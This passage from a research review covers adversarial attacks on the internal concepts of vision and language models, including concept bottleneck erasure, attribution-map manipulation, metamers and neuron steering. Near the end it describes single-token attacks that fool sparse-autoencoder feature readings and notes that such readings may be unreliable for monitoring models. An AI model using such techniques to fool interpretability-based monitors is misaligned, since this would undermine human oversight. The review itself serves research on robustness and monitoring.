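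The main test was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the book to" with "Anna". The standard version got 99.6% of such prompts right and the main robust version 99.4%, so any internal difference between them doesn't come from one being better at the task. On ordinary text, the attack raised the standard version's loss by 1.64 and the robust version's by only 0.36.

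Elimadi trained matching SAEs on one layer of each model. The reconstruction error was 2.7% lower for the robust model, and 1,196 of its SAE features were active at the relevant words, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the standard model. A measure that needs no SAE also showed that more of the variation in the robust models' activations lay along a small number of directions. Elimadi treats this as confirmation that the representation is simpler. But it also suggests an alternative explanation for the ResNet-18 result, for which Gorton and Lewis had found none. Activations that vary mostly along a few directions are easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap.

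A circuit is a part of the network that can produce a particular behaviour on its own. Elimadi treated GPT-2 Small as a graph of 156 components, with 32,491 edges that carry the output of one component to a later one. To find a circuit, Elimadi first ran the model on the normal prompt and on a copy with the names swapped. An algorithm then uses gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to the choice of name. The k highest-ranked edges keep their values from the normal prompt, and every other edge gets its value from the swapped prompt.

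Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives. Let Y be the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Then

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(swapped)) / (Y(normal) − Y(swapped))

If Y is 4 on the normal prompt and −4 on the swapped one, a circuit that gives 2.8 has a faithfulness of (2.8 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 85%. The table shows the faithfulness Elimadi measured for circuits of different sizes.

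| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

Both models first reach 85% with 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, so at that level the robust model's simpler representation doesn't come with a smaller circuit. The standard model reaches 90% with 4,000 edges and 95% with 16,000, while the robust model reaches them with 1,000 and 2,000. In the standard model, the last part of the behaviour seems to depend on thousands of weak connections.

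The direction of the difference is more certain than the exact ratios. Elimadi tested only certain sizes and recorded the smallest that reached each level. The standard model missed 90% by about one point at 2,000 edges, so a slightly lower threshold would have halved the ratio at that level. The robust model reached 97% at 2,000 edges but fell to 92% at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

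The same pattern appeared in the other robust versions and in a second pair of models trained on different text, where the edge counts at 95% were 8,000 and 2,000. However, each set of robust models had only one standard model for comparison. Elimadi used 200 prompts for the circuits and didn't measure how much the results vary between training runs or samples of prompts. The ranking method may also miss smaller circuits that would work.

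### A simpler interior can still be fragile

Elimadi compared normal prompts with name-swapped ones and did not attack the circuits or the SAE features. The results therefore show how a robust model is organised on clean inputs, but not whether an attack can change what its features indicate.

The two-unit bird network shows why these are different questions. Its wing reading is fragile even though its two features don't overlap and the circuit for the label is a single path through one unit, the smallest circuit possible.

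In the interference formula, reducing overlap shrinks the sum but doesn't change a_j, the feature's own strength. Earlier layers compute a_j from the input, and if that computation is fragile, an attacker can change a_j directly. Less interference would probably help a concept whose readings are unstable because other features overlap with it, but it can't help when the concept's own detector is unstable.

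A model may also use fewer features because it has become worse at the task. Elimadi tested a second task, in which a prompt gives the year an event began and the model should predict a later year for its end. The robust model used 36% fewer SAE features than the standard model but performed worse. Its score, the probability it assigned to later years minus the probability it assigned to all other years, was 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the standard model. The score fell steadily as the models became more robust. Elimadi therefore doesn't count the drop in features on this task as evidence of a cleaner mechanism.

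## Attacks aimed at internal concepts while the label stays the same

The most direct way to test whether a concept reading is stable is to attack it. The attacker still perturbs only the input, but tries to change a score inside the network instead of the label. If s is the score behind a verdict such as "red wing", the attack solves

maximise |s(R(x + δ)) − s(R(x))| over δ in S, subject to ŷ(x + δ) = ŷ(x)

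The constraint matters because a perturbation that makes the network label a cardinal as a gull would probably change the wing reading too.

### Keeping the label in place

An unchanged label is a yes-or-no condition, so it gives PGD no gradient to follow. Attackers therefore add a term that penalises movement away from the original label. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) does this for networks that compute their labels from a vector h(x) of concepts they have learned themselves. Given an image x with label y and a target image x_t from another class, the attack minimises

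‖h(x + δ) − h(x_t)‖₂ + λ · L(θ, x + δ, y)

where λ is the weight of the label term. In the main example, x is a handwritten 9 and x_t is a 2. The attack succeeds if the label is still 9 but the concept values resemble those of a 2. Without the label term, this would be much the same as Engstrom and colleagues' constrained inversion.

Requiring the label to stay the same also affects comparisons between networks. If no allowed perturbation changes a network's label, the attacker can use all of them. On a standard network, many of the perturbations that move a concept furthest also change the label, so the attacker can't use them. A fixed-label attack therefore gives the attacker more freedom against a robust network. If the robust network's concept readings still move less, the constraint doesn't explain the difference.

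### Single units in networks and in a monkey's brain

The simplest internal reading is the activation of one unit. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured how far an attack could move each unit in the last hidden layer. For a unit with response r_i and an ℓ2 budget ε, their measure is

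E[max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ)|] / σ_i

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the unit's responses to clean images. A value of 1 means that an attack can move the unit about as much as its response typically varies between photographs. The attack ignores the label, so it can move a unit at least as far as a fixed-label attack could.

In a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the average sensitivity of units was above 10. Units in two networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 were much less sensitive.

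For comparison, the researchers attacked 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They couldn't compute gradients through a brain, so they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the recorded responses and attacked that model. They then showed the monkey the perturbed images, refitted the model to the new recordings, and repeated the process over six days. The response change at ε = 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

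The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the standard network's units, but slightly more sensitive than the robust networks' units. A perturbation with an average length of 4.0 was enough to make a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as to images from its most preferred one. Perturbations at ε = 1 already changed the sites' responses, but people who were asked whether a perturbed image differed from the original were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

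The monkey figures are lower bounds on the sites' sensitivity, because the attacks came from an imperfect model of the brain. The network figures are lower bounds too, but probably much closer to the true values, because Guo and colleagues had the networks' gradients and took the best of 100 attacks of 250 steps each. Robust units therefore seem to be at least as stable as these sites.

That doesn't make the robust units very stable. If a standard unit moves by a little over ten standard deviations and a recording site moves a tenth as far, the site moves by about one standard deviation and a robust unit by somewhat less. This is a rough calculation from averages, but a shift of that size could move many readings across a threshold.

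Guo and colleagues had asked how primate vision can seem so robust when its units are so sensitive. *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, by Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), argues that this is a paradox only if a few neurons carry the object's category. If the attacks did not fool the monkey, which the comment assumes but nobody tested, the category must depend on a large population of neurons. The comment also argues that stable units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable system.

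The same objection applies to concepts in a robust network. Suppose a probe averages 2,048 units that vary independently on clean images. The standard deviation of the average is then about 45 times smaller than that of a single unit. If a perturbation shifts every unit by a tenth of its standard deviation in the same direction, the probe's reading moves by about 4.5 of its own standard deviations. An attacker may not be able to shift all the units together, but measuring one unit at a time can't rule that out.

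### Erasing named concepts

Sinha and colleagues ran fixed-label attacks on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then compute the label from them. The datasets were handwritten digits with 12 concepts, bird photographs with 112, and knee X-rays with ten clinical measurements such as bone spacing. Ten of the digit concepts name the digit itself, so erasing the "is a 4" concept, for example, turns it off while the label stays 4.

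The attacks used 500 test images from each dataset, minus those with a wrong label or poor concept predictions. For each concept the network found in an image, a separate attack tried to push that concept's probability below one half without changing the label. The X-ray concepts and severity grade are numbers, so for X-rays a concept counted as erased if its value changed by more than 2, and the attack penalised changes in the grade.

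The researchers trained the models in three ways. In joint training, the model learns concepts and labels together. In sequential training, it learns the concepts first, and these are then frozen. In hybrid training, it learns the concepts first and then continues learning both concepts and labels. The table shows the share of targeted concepts that the attacks erased.

| Training | Attack | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
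|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | On the label only | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Joint | On the concept | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | On the concept | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | On the concept | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, adversarial on concepts | On the concept | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, adversarial on concepts | On the concept | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Attacks could change about two thirds of the concepts in the jointly trained models without changing the label. The label attack, which has no concept term, erased almost none, so a network's behaviour under label attacks is a poor guide to how stable its concepts are. However, the published procedure stops when the label changes, so the label attack may have run too briefly to disturb much else.

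Concepts learned together with the label were easier to erase than concepts learned first and then frozen. Sinha and colleagues had expected this because joint training makes the concept scores more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the label.

Adversarial training on the concept loss cut erasure in the joint models by about two thirds on digits, half on birds and over 90% on X-rays, and in the hybrid models by similar or larger proportions. But on birds, it raised the hybrid model's label error from 21% to 28% and its concept error from 11% to 18%.

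Another attack removed present concepts and added absent ones at the same time. Sinha and colleagues measured the overlap between the concepts found before and after the attack, dividing the number present both times by the number present at either time. For the hybrid bird model, adversarial training raised this overlap from 0.25 to 0.54. If the network finds 30 concepts before the attack and 30 after, an overlap of 0.25 means that 12 are the same. An overlap of 0.54 means that 21 are the same, so the attack would still replace nine of the defended model's concepts while the predicted species stayed the same.

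The X-ray results may overstate the defence's robustness. Doubling the attack budget raised erasure from 62% to 74% in the undefended joint model but left it at 1% in the defended hybrid model. This could be real stability, but masked gradients would produce the same pattern. The researchers tested the defence only with their own gradient-based attacks, and there is no equivalent of AutoAttack for concepts. The paper lists budgets of 30, 0.2 and 10 for the three datasets, apparently on different scales, so the erasure rates don't translate directly to a budget such as 8/255.

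### The missing comparison

Sinha and colleagues showed that training against concept attacks protects concepts. They did not show whether ordinary adversarial training also does so as a side effect, because none of the defended models were trained the way Mądry and colleagues proposed, with attacks that target only the label loss.

It is also unclear which loss produced the protection. In the main text, the network learns to predict the correct concepts from the perturbed images. In the appendix's pseudocode, the perturbations still target the concepts, but the network learns to predict the correct label from them. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a label loss on perturbed images produced much of the improvement, which would be encouraging for label-only training.

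The bird model computes 200 species scores from 112 concept scores with a single linear layer. The differences between the species' weight vectors can span all 112 dimensions, so it may be impossible to change the concept scores without changing some margin. In the digit model, ten classes constrain at most nine of the 12 dimensions. By the margin argument, label-only training should therefore restrain the bird concepts more than it restrains an arbitrary property in ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions.

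But as in the two-unit network, a concept can still flip without changing the label if the margin is large enough. Bird concepts are also highly redundant, since eight yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish 200 species. Label-only training would penalise an attack that shifted many concepts against the label, but might barely penalise the loss of one.

Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared bottleneck models with standard classifiers, but they perturbed an image generator's codes instead of pixels and did not compare adversarially trained models. They found that a bottleneck changes which perturbations a network is sensitive to, without removing the sensitivity. Under optimised attacks on generated bird images, the bottleneck model withstood changes to the generator's general code better than the standard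 classifier did, but withstood changes to the generator's concept code less well. The number of flipped concepts poorly predicted whether the label changed, and the distance the whole vector of concept scores moved was a better predictor.

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied the smallest change to the concept scores that flips the label, and reports that a new training penalty raised it from 0.46 to over 4,200. The penalty depends only on the annotated concepts and the head's weights, so it doesn't directly make the concept scores less sensitive to pixels. The larger number is also hard to interpret, because two vectors of 312 scores between 0 and 1 are at most 17.7 apart.

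Adversarial training also doesn't seem to stop concept scores from relying on the wrong part of the image, a problem that Saralajew and colleagues found in bird models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) measures how much concept predictors rely on features outside a concept's own region. After adversarial training, this leakage was still between 0.6 and 0.9. On real photographs, completely masking the relevant region reduced concept prediction accuracy by at most 15%.

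### Labels that survive wrong concepts

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) built a network whose label can stay the same when an attack changes its concepts. The network first predicts a set of attributes (the concepts), and a separate probability model then computes the label from them. In one dataset, each picture contains five handwritten digits and the label is their sum. Chen and Zhao used only certain combinations of digits, so that any two classes differ in all five positions.

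The method treats any combination that differs from a valid one in at most two digits as evidence for the valid one's class. Suppose 1-1-1-1-1 and 2-2-2-2-2 are valid, and an attack makes the network read the first picture as 7, giving 7-1-1-1-1. Adding up the digits would give 11, but the nearest valid combination is still 1-1-1-1-1, which gives the correct label, 5. Error-correcting codes repair garbled messages in the same way.

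When an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 targeted one digit, this network kept over 80% label accuracy, while an earlier version without the correction fell below 40%. At large budgets, the network misread the attacked digit almost every time. The attacked concept therefore had almost no robustness, and the network's considerable label robustness under these attacks came from redundancy.

The correction worked less well on traffic signs, because an attack on one attribute also disturbed others. In that dataset, for example, diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a network may use the shape to decide the colour. Training on images attacked at a randomly chosen attribute, again rather than at the label, reduced these side effects.

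An attack can also change the label while the predicted concepts stay the same. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) modified PGD to reverse pixel changes that are about to flip a concept. The modified attack changed the label and left every concept prediction intact on 57.4% of bird test images, compared with 16.2% for ordinary PGD.

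Even in a model that computes its label only from concepts, the label can change while the list of present concepts stays the same, because the head uses the exact scores rather than the yes-or-no verdicts. If ten concepts each fall from 0.95 to 0.55, all ten still count as present, so the list does not show the change. If each has a weight of 1 in the margin, the margin falls by 4, which may be enough to change the predicted species.

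Opsahl and Antun also question the bird dataset itself. In their models, about half the images had 15 or more wrong concept predictions out of 112, which they consider about as good as random guessing. Sinha and colleagues used a different network and filtered out images with poor concept accuracy. Still, some of the bird concepts that the attacks erased may never have reliably indicated the properties they were named after.

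### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, often by displaying the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in an early study that a barely visible perturbation can rearrange such a map. In this attack, the perturbation must usually stay within an ℓ∞ budget and leave the predicted class unchanged, according to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023).

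The gradient of a score can change greatly while the score barely changes. Suppose the score includes a small ripple, 0.01 · sin(1000u), where u is the value of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The ripple adds or subtracts at most 0.01, but its slope varies between −10 and 10. Changing the pixel by about 0.003, less than one step in an ordinary image file, can move the slope from one extreme to the other. A map based on this gradient could mark the pixel as strong evidence for the class in one image and strong evidence against it in an almost identical one.

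Adversarial training gives the network little reason to remove such a ripple, because it hardly affects the worst-case loss. Robust attribution training addresses the map directly. One way is to add a penalty on how far an attack can move the map A(x):

E[L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over δ in S of ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖]

Sinha and colleagues cite several methods for making attributions more robust, but point out that these don't apply directly to a bottleneck model, because they deal with explanations computed after the prediction.

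*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) combines several explanation methods without changing the network. If the combined map is harder to manipulate, part of the original instability must have come from the explanation method. Either way, an attribution map, like the readable gradients of robust networks, describes only how the output depends on the pixels, so a fragile map is weak evidence that the concept is fragile.

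### What label attacks do to hidden concepts

Ordinary attacks on the label can also disturb a network's internal concepts. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in five standard ImageNet networks. They altered photographs from eight classes until the networks gave a chosen wrong label, such as "banana" for a fire truck, and compared the activations before and after.

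The attacked activations were close to the clean ones in early layers and increasingly different in later ones. In the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity between the two fell to almost 0.2 under PGD. Cianfarani and colleagues had earlier measured a similar fall, also under label attacks, in a standard network but not in a robust one.

The researchers looked for concepts by approximating a layer's activations A as a product WM. Each row of M is a direction that recurs across images, and W gives each direction's strength at each place in each image. One direction in a ResNet-18 corresponded to windshields. After an attack changed the label from "fire truck" to "taxi", the windshield direction highlighted different areas, other concepts changed in importance, and a new direction appeared that the researchers couldn't interpret. An attack that searched for the smallest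 successful perturbation altered the fewest concepts.

The change in activations was concentrated in relatively few directions. In ResNet-50, under 3% of the possible components accounted for half the variance in this change. Moving the activations along just one of the main directions often produced the wrong label. For a given wrong label, these directions were similar whatever the original class. This fits the earlier finding that the best attack for changing one class into another depends on the directions the network uses for those classes.

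These results do not necessarily show that the concepts changed, because Mikriukov and colleagues found the directions separately for clean and attacked images. Two separate fits can differ even when the underlying concepts are the same. Comparing directions fitted to two sets of clean images would show how much of the difference comes from refitting. A fixed probe, trained once on clean activations, avoids the problem. Su and colleagues used something close to this, a nearest-average classifier, to trace most of the damage to later layers.

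### Changed concepts and fragile instruments

A reading can flip because the network's representation of the property has changed or because the tool that produces the reading is unreliable. Probes are classifiers, so attackers can exploit their weaknesses as they can with any other classifier.

Some tools for measuring concepts are unstable even without an attack. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates a layer's activations for examples of a concept from its activations for random examples. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) computed the vector for "tail" in a VGG16 network with 50 different random seeds and used each version to retrieve pictures of cats. The share of cat pictures retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%. The network and pictures stayed the same, so all of this variation came from how the vector was computed. Soni and colleagues cut the standard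 deviation from 21 percentage points to 6 by altering the examples to move the concept and random groups further apart and by averaging several classifiers.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed a single input token to attack the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 language models. The attack uses gradients to choose promising replacement tokens, tries a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats. Some attacks tried to switch one SAE feature on or off. Others changed the whole set of active features, either as much as possible or towards the set for an unrelated text.

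For whole sets of features, Li and colleagues measured the share of the k most active features that two texts have in common. They started from pairs of texts with little in common, such as a harmful request and a harmless one. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap with the target text. The attacks worked in most of the settings tested, yet the language model's own activations hardly changed. The researchers conclude that SAE readings may be unsuitable for monitoring models without further processing.

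Part of this fragility comes from how an SAE selects features. Suppose it keeps the two strongest of four features, whose scores are 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. If an attack changes the scores to 0.98, 0.97, 1.00 and 0.99, the SAE selects the other two features. The overlap with the original selection is then zero, even though the vector of scores has moved by only about 2% of its length.

The activations move only slightly, which suggests that the tool used to read concepts from them is fragile. This isn't proof, because a small change in the whole vector can be a large change for a single concept. Replacing one word can also change what a text is about, especially when the text has only 10 to 20 tokens. To distinguish a fragile tool from a real change in the model's concepts, researchers would have to check whether the model's behaviour changes along with the tool's output, as Tiwari and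 colleagues did when they deleted features and counted how many answers flipped.

A concept bottleneck model predicts the label from its concept scores, so the scores are part of the network. An attack that erases "red wing" changes a value that the head uses, and the label stays the same because the other scores outweigh the change. Sinha and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence of fragile internal concepts than any attack on a separate probe or SAE.

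## Whether robust models share human categories

Researchers who attack a network's concept predictions usually assume that a small perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows, so they count any change in the predictions as an error. But if an attacker visibly changes a bird's wing from red to brown, a network that still predicts "red wing" is wrong, even though its prediction is stable. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore certain differences between pictures, which helps only if people ignore those differences too.

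### When the label ought to change

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for small perturbations that change the class people see but not the network's label. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, the reverse of the ordinary kind.

Training a network to give a constant label inside a norm ball can cause this error. Let ε*(x) be the length of the smallest change to the image x that makes a person see a different class. Training with a budget ε teaches the network to give the same label to every image within ε of x. If ε is larger than ε*(x), some of those images belong to another class, and the objective rewards the network for mislabelling them. A smaller budget avoids this, but it leaves the network untrained against longer changes that people hardly notice, such as a slight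 rotation. No radius solves both problems, because distance between pixel values doesn't match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that does match is as hard as the classification task itself, since a program with such a distance could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

In one ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. Altering part of an object takes a much smaller change. Suppose a red wing bar covers 100 pixels, and lowering the red value of each by 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) makes the bar look brown. This change has an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √100 = 3.0, the budget Engstrom and colleagues used to train their robust network. If the bar distinguishes two species, training at that budget trains the network to ignore it.

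Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, where networks can withstand large perturbations. For each test digit, their algorithm found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within the permitted perturbation size. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new label.

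The algorithm succeeded on 21 of 100 digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. The handmade changes succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4. Another version of the algorithm, which changed about 26 pixels and could change each by any amount, succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. The table shows how often three networks gave the algorithm's successful images the new label that people saw in them.

| Network | About 26 pixels changed | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ∞ budget 0.4 |
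|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The robust networks agreed with people less often in every column. The middle column includes only 21 images, of which the undefended network classified seven correctly and the ℓ∞-trained network none. But the pattern also held across a range of training budgets, with networks trained on larger budgets detecting less often that the digit had changed. Even networks trained to resist perturbations below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

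A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't ensure that a network labels images as people do. One defence comes with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, the network's answer is correct and no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter it. On the algorithm's 100 images with changes up to that limit, this network gave the digit's original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it matched people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but many of the original labels it guarantees no longer fit the changed images.

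These errors don't show up in ordinary test accuracy because MNIST contains few borderline digits. Its digits are centred and straightened, so a crude property can predict the class. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and perturbations of 0.4 can't change it much, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Tramèr and colleagues call such properties overly robust features. Like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, they predict a dataset's labels but aren't what people use to classify the images. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

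The usual perturbation budgets for photographs are smaller relative to the differences between classes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the standard budget of 8/255, reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. The problem should therefore be rarer with photographs, though Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study suggests that it still occurs.

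### Model metamers

A network may also treat two very different pictures as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated such pictures, called model metamers, and showed them to people. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network as a natural image does. The term comes from the study of perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as certain mixtures of coloured light.

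To make one, the researchers recorded a photograph's activations at that layer, started from random noise, and used gradient descent on the pixels for 24,000 steps to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the photograph's activations and A′ is the synthetic image's. The method resembles representation inversion, but it covers layers throughout the network. As with inversion, the network gives both images the same label. The researchers discarded any metamer whose activations didn't match far better than those of random image pairs.

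If a network discards only differences that don't matter to people, people should be able to recognise its metamers. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons, such as a dog, a chair or an airplane. The images came from 400 photographs, and nobody saw both a photograph and its metamer. Each experiment had about 20 participants. Guessing would be correct 6% of the time, and people in an earlier laboratory version recognised 89% of unaltered photographs.

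For all ten standard networks, people recognised the metamers from early layers but did little better than chance on those from the last layers. Many of the last-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on restyled photographs, which discourage a network from relying on texture.

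Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every vision network that Feather and colleagues tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. The gain had a partial η² above 0.85, meaning that the type of training accounted for over 85% of the variation in recognition that remained after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The gain was therefore large relative to how much it varied between participants, though partial η² doesn't give its size in percentage points. The networks were never trained on anything like the noise from which the metamers started, so adversarial training changed what the networks are insensitive to far outside the perturbation budget.

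Late-layer metamers from robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs in every case, and many were unrecognisable. The 16-way choice also makes recognition look better than it is, since a person who can make out only a wheel can rule out most of the icons.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks, which largely recognised the same ones that people did. Much of what a standard network wrongly ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by matching the activations of several networks at once, which should cancel peculiarities that the networks don't share. Groups of convolutional networks, standard or robust, gave recognisable late-layer metamers.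 Groups of robust transformers gave images that looked natural but scored poorly on recognition. The experiment measured recognition with other networks, so the scores are only a stand-in for human judgement.

### Why recognisable metamers and robustness come apart

Across 26 vision networks, robust accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with how recognisable the networks' metamers were. Most of this correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smooths its activations before shrinking them, which prevents false patterns. The other has a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often.

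The dissociation makes sense because the two tests check opposite conditions. For a network to be robust on a photograph of a cardinal, it must label every picture that looks the same to a person "cardinal". For its metamers of that photograph to be recognisable, every picture that produces the same activations must look like a cardinal to a person. A network that labels any mostly red picture "cardinal" can meet the first condition, because a faint perturbation can't remove that much red. It fails the second if the search for metamers produces a red smear.

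Passing the metamer test doesn't prove that a network has human-like categories either. A network that copied its input would pass, because it would discard nothing. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may keep properties such as pose and store them separately from the object's identity. Such a system could classify a bird consistently while still representing its poses differently. It would also suit concept readings, because it would keep information about the wing even where the species label doesn't depend on it.

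### Perturbations that change what people see

The best evidence that robust networks share something with people comes from attacks that work on both. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed photographs to change the labels that ResNet-50 networks gave them, then asked 119 people to classify the photographs. The photographs came from the nine animal classes of Restricted ImageNet. People saw each one for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine classes.

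The perturbations had ℓ2 lengths of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random perturbations of length 30 don't affect people's answers, and perturbations computed on a standard network hardly affected them. But perturbations computed on a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3.0 changed people's answers about 90% of the time at length 30.

Gaziv and colleagues could also choose which class people reported. When they altered a photograph towards a target class, people reported that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same limit, had no effect. The method worked about as well on photographs from other collections (51% and 55%) and reached 70% when the starting image was pure noise.

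The effect is stronger evidence because a perturbation of length 30 is ten times the training budget, so adversarial training didn't require it. The robust network must have learned something about what makes an animal look like a dog or a fish to a person. The match isn't exact, though, since people typically needed about twice as much perturbation as a second robust network, trained from different random weights, before their answers changed as often.

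The experiment also tests agreement in only one direction, by producing images that the network confidently classifies as the target and checking whether people agree. A network and a person can both recognize a very typical dog and still disagree about the boundary between dogs and wolves.

### Steering neurons in the monkey brain

Similar experiments have used neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, where Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity to perturbations. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. They used 800 photographs to fit each network to the responses of recording sites in areas specialised for faces. Both networks then predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

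The researchers next used each network to alter ten photographs in steps, each meant to raise or lower a site's response by a set amount. At the five most reliable sites in the first monkey, the correlation between the intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 for the robust network's images and 0.47 for the standard network's. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network's images seemed to emphasise the outlines of faces, while the standard network's emphasised hair and fur.

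Two networks can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ in how well they can be used to change those responses, because natural images vary very little in some directions. Suppose a neuron responds only to a feature a, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs, and a model predicts its response as a + 3b, where b has a standard deviation of only 0.01. On photographs, b adds so little error that the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at above 0.99. But a gradient attack on the model mostly changes b, so a step of length 1 raises the model's prediction by 3.2 and the neuron's response by only 0.3. Srinivas and colleagues explain readable gradients in a similar way.

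Later comparisons found the same contrast in more networks. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a summary of a conference talk, reports that an adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained vision transformer steered neurons consistently, with images that looked more "shape-like" than those of other models. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, a 2026 conference abstract, adds that models which fail at steering tend to produce fine, high-frequency patterns. Some of these models could still predict which of the other models' images would work. Their features evidently included what the neurons respond to, but their gradients did not lead to images that steered the neurons. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) also distinguishes robust from standard networks by the directions in which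 small changes matter.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to shift the activity of a group of neural sites in a chosen direction without changing it in other ways. They usually recorded about ten sites at a time. Subtle changes to the images typically shifted the response by 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, about two and a half times the unintended change. The model had predicted a larger and more precise effect, so the model of these neurons is still partly wrong.

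The monkey experiments support the view that adversarial training produces features closer to those in primate vision. They are less informative about categories, because many neurons contribute to recognising an object, and two systems could combine similar features in different ways.

### Images that divide robust classifiers

One direct way to compare categories is to find images that classifiers label differently and ask people which label is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte did this in 2020 with networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When a standard and a robust network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one's label. When two robust networks disagreed, the image was often unrecognisable, which made people's answers hard to interpret.

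Reznik and colleagues avoided unrecognisable images by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. For each pair of robust classifiers and each pair of classes, such as "lion" and "race car", an evolutionary algorithm varied BigGAN's 130 input settings until one classifier gave a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". Four classifiers and eight classes gave six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes. The researchers made three images for each combination, or 1,008 in total.

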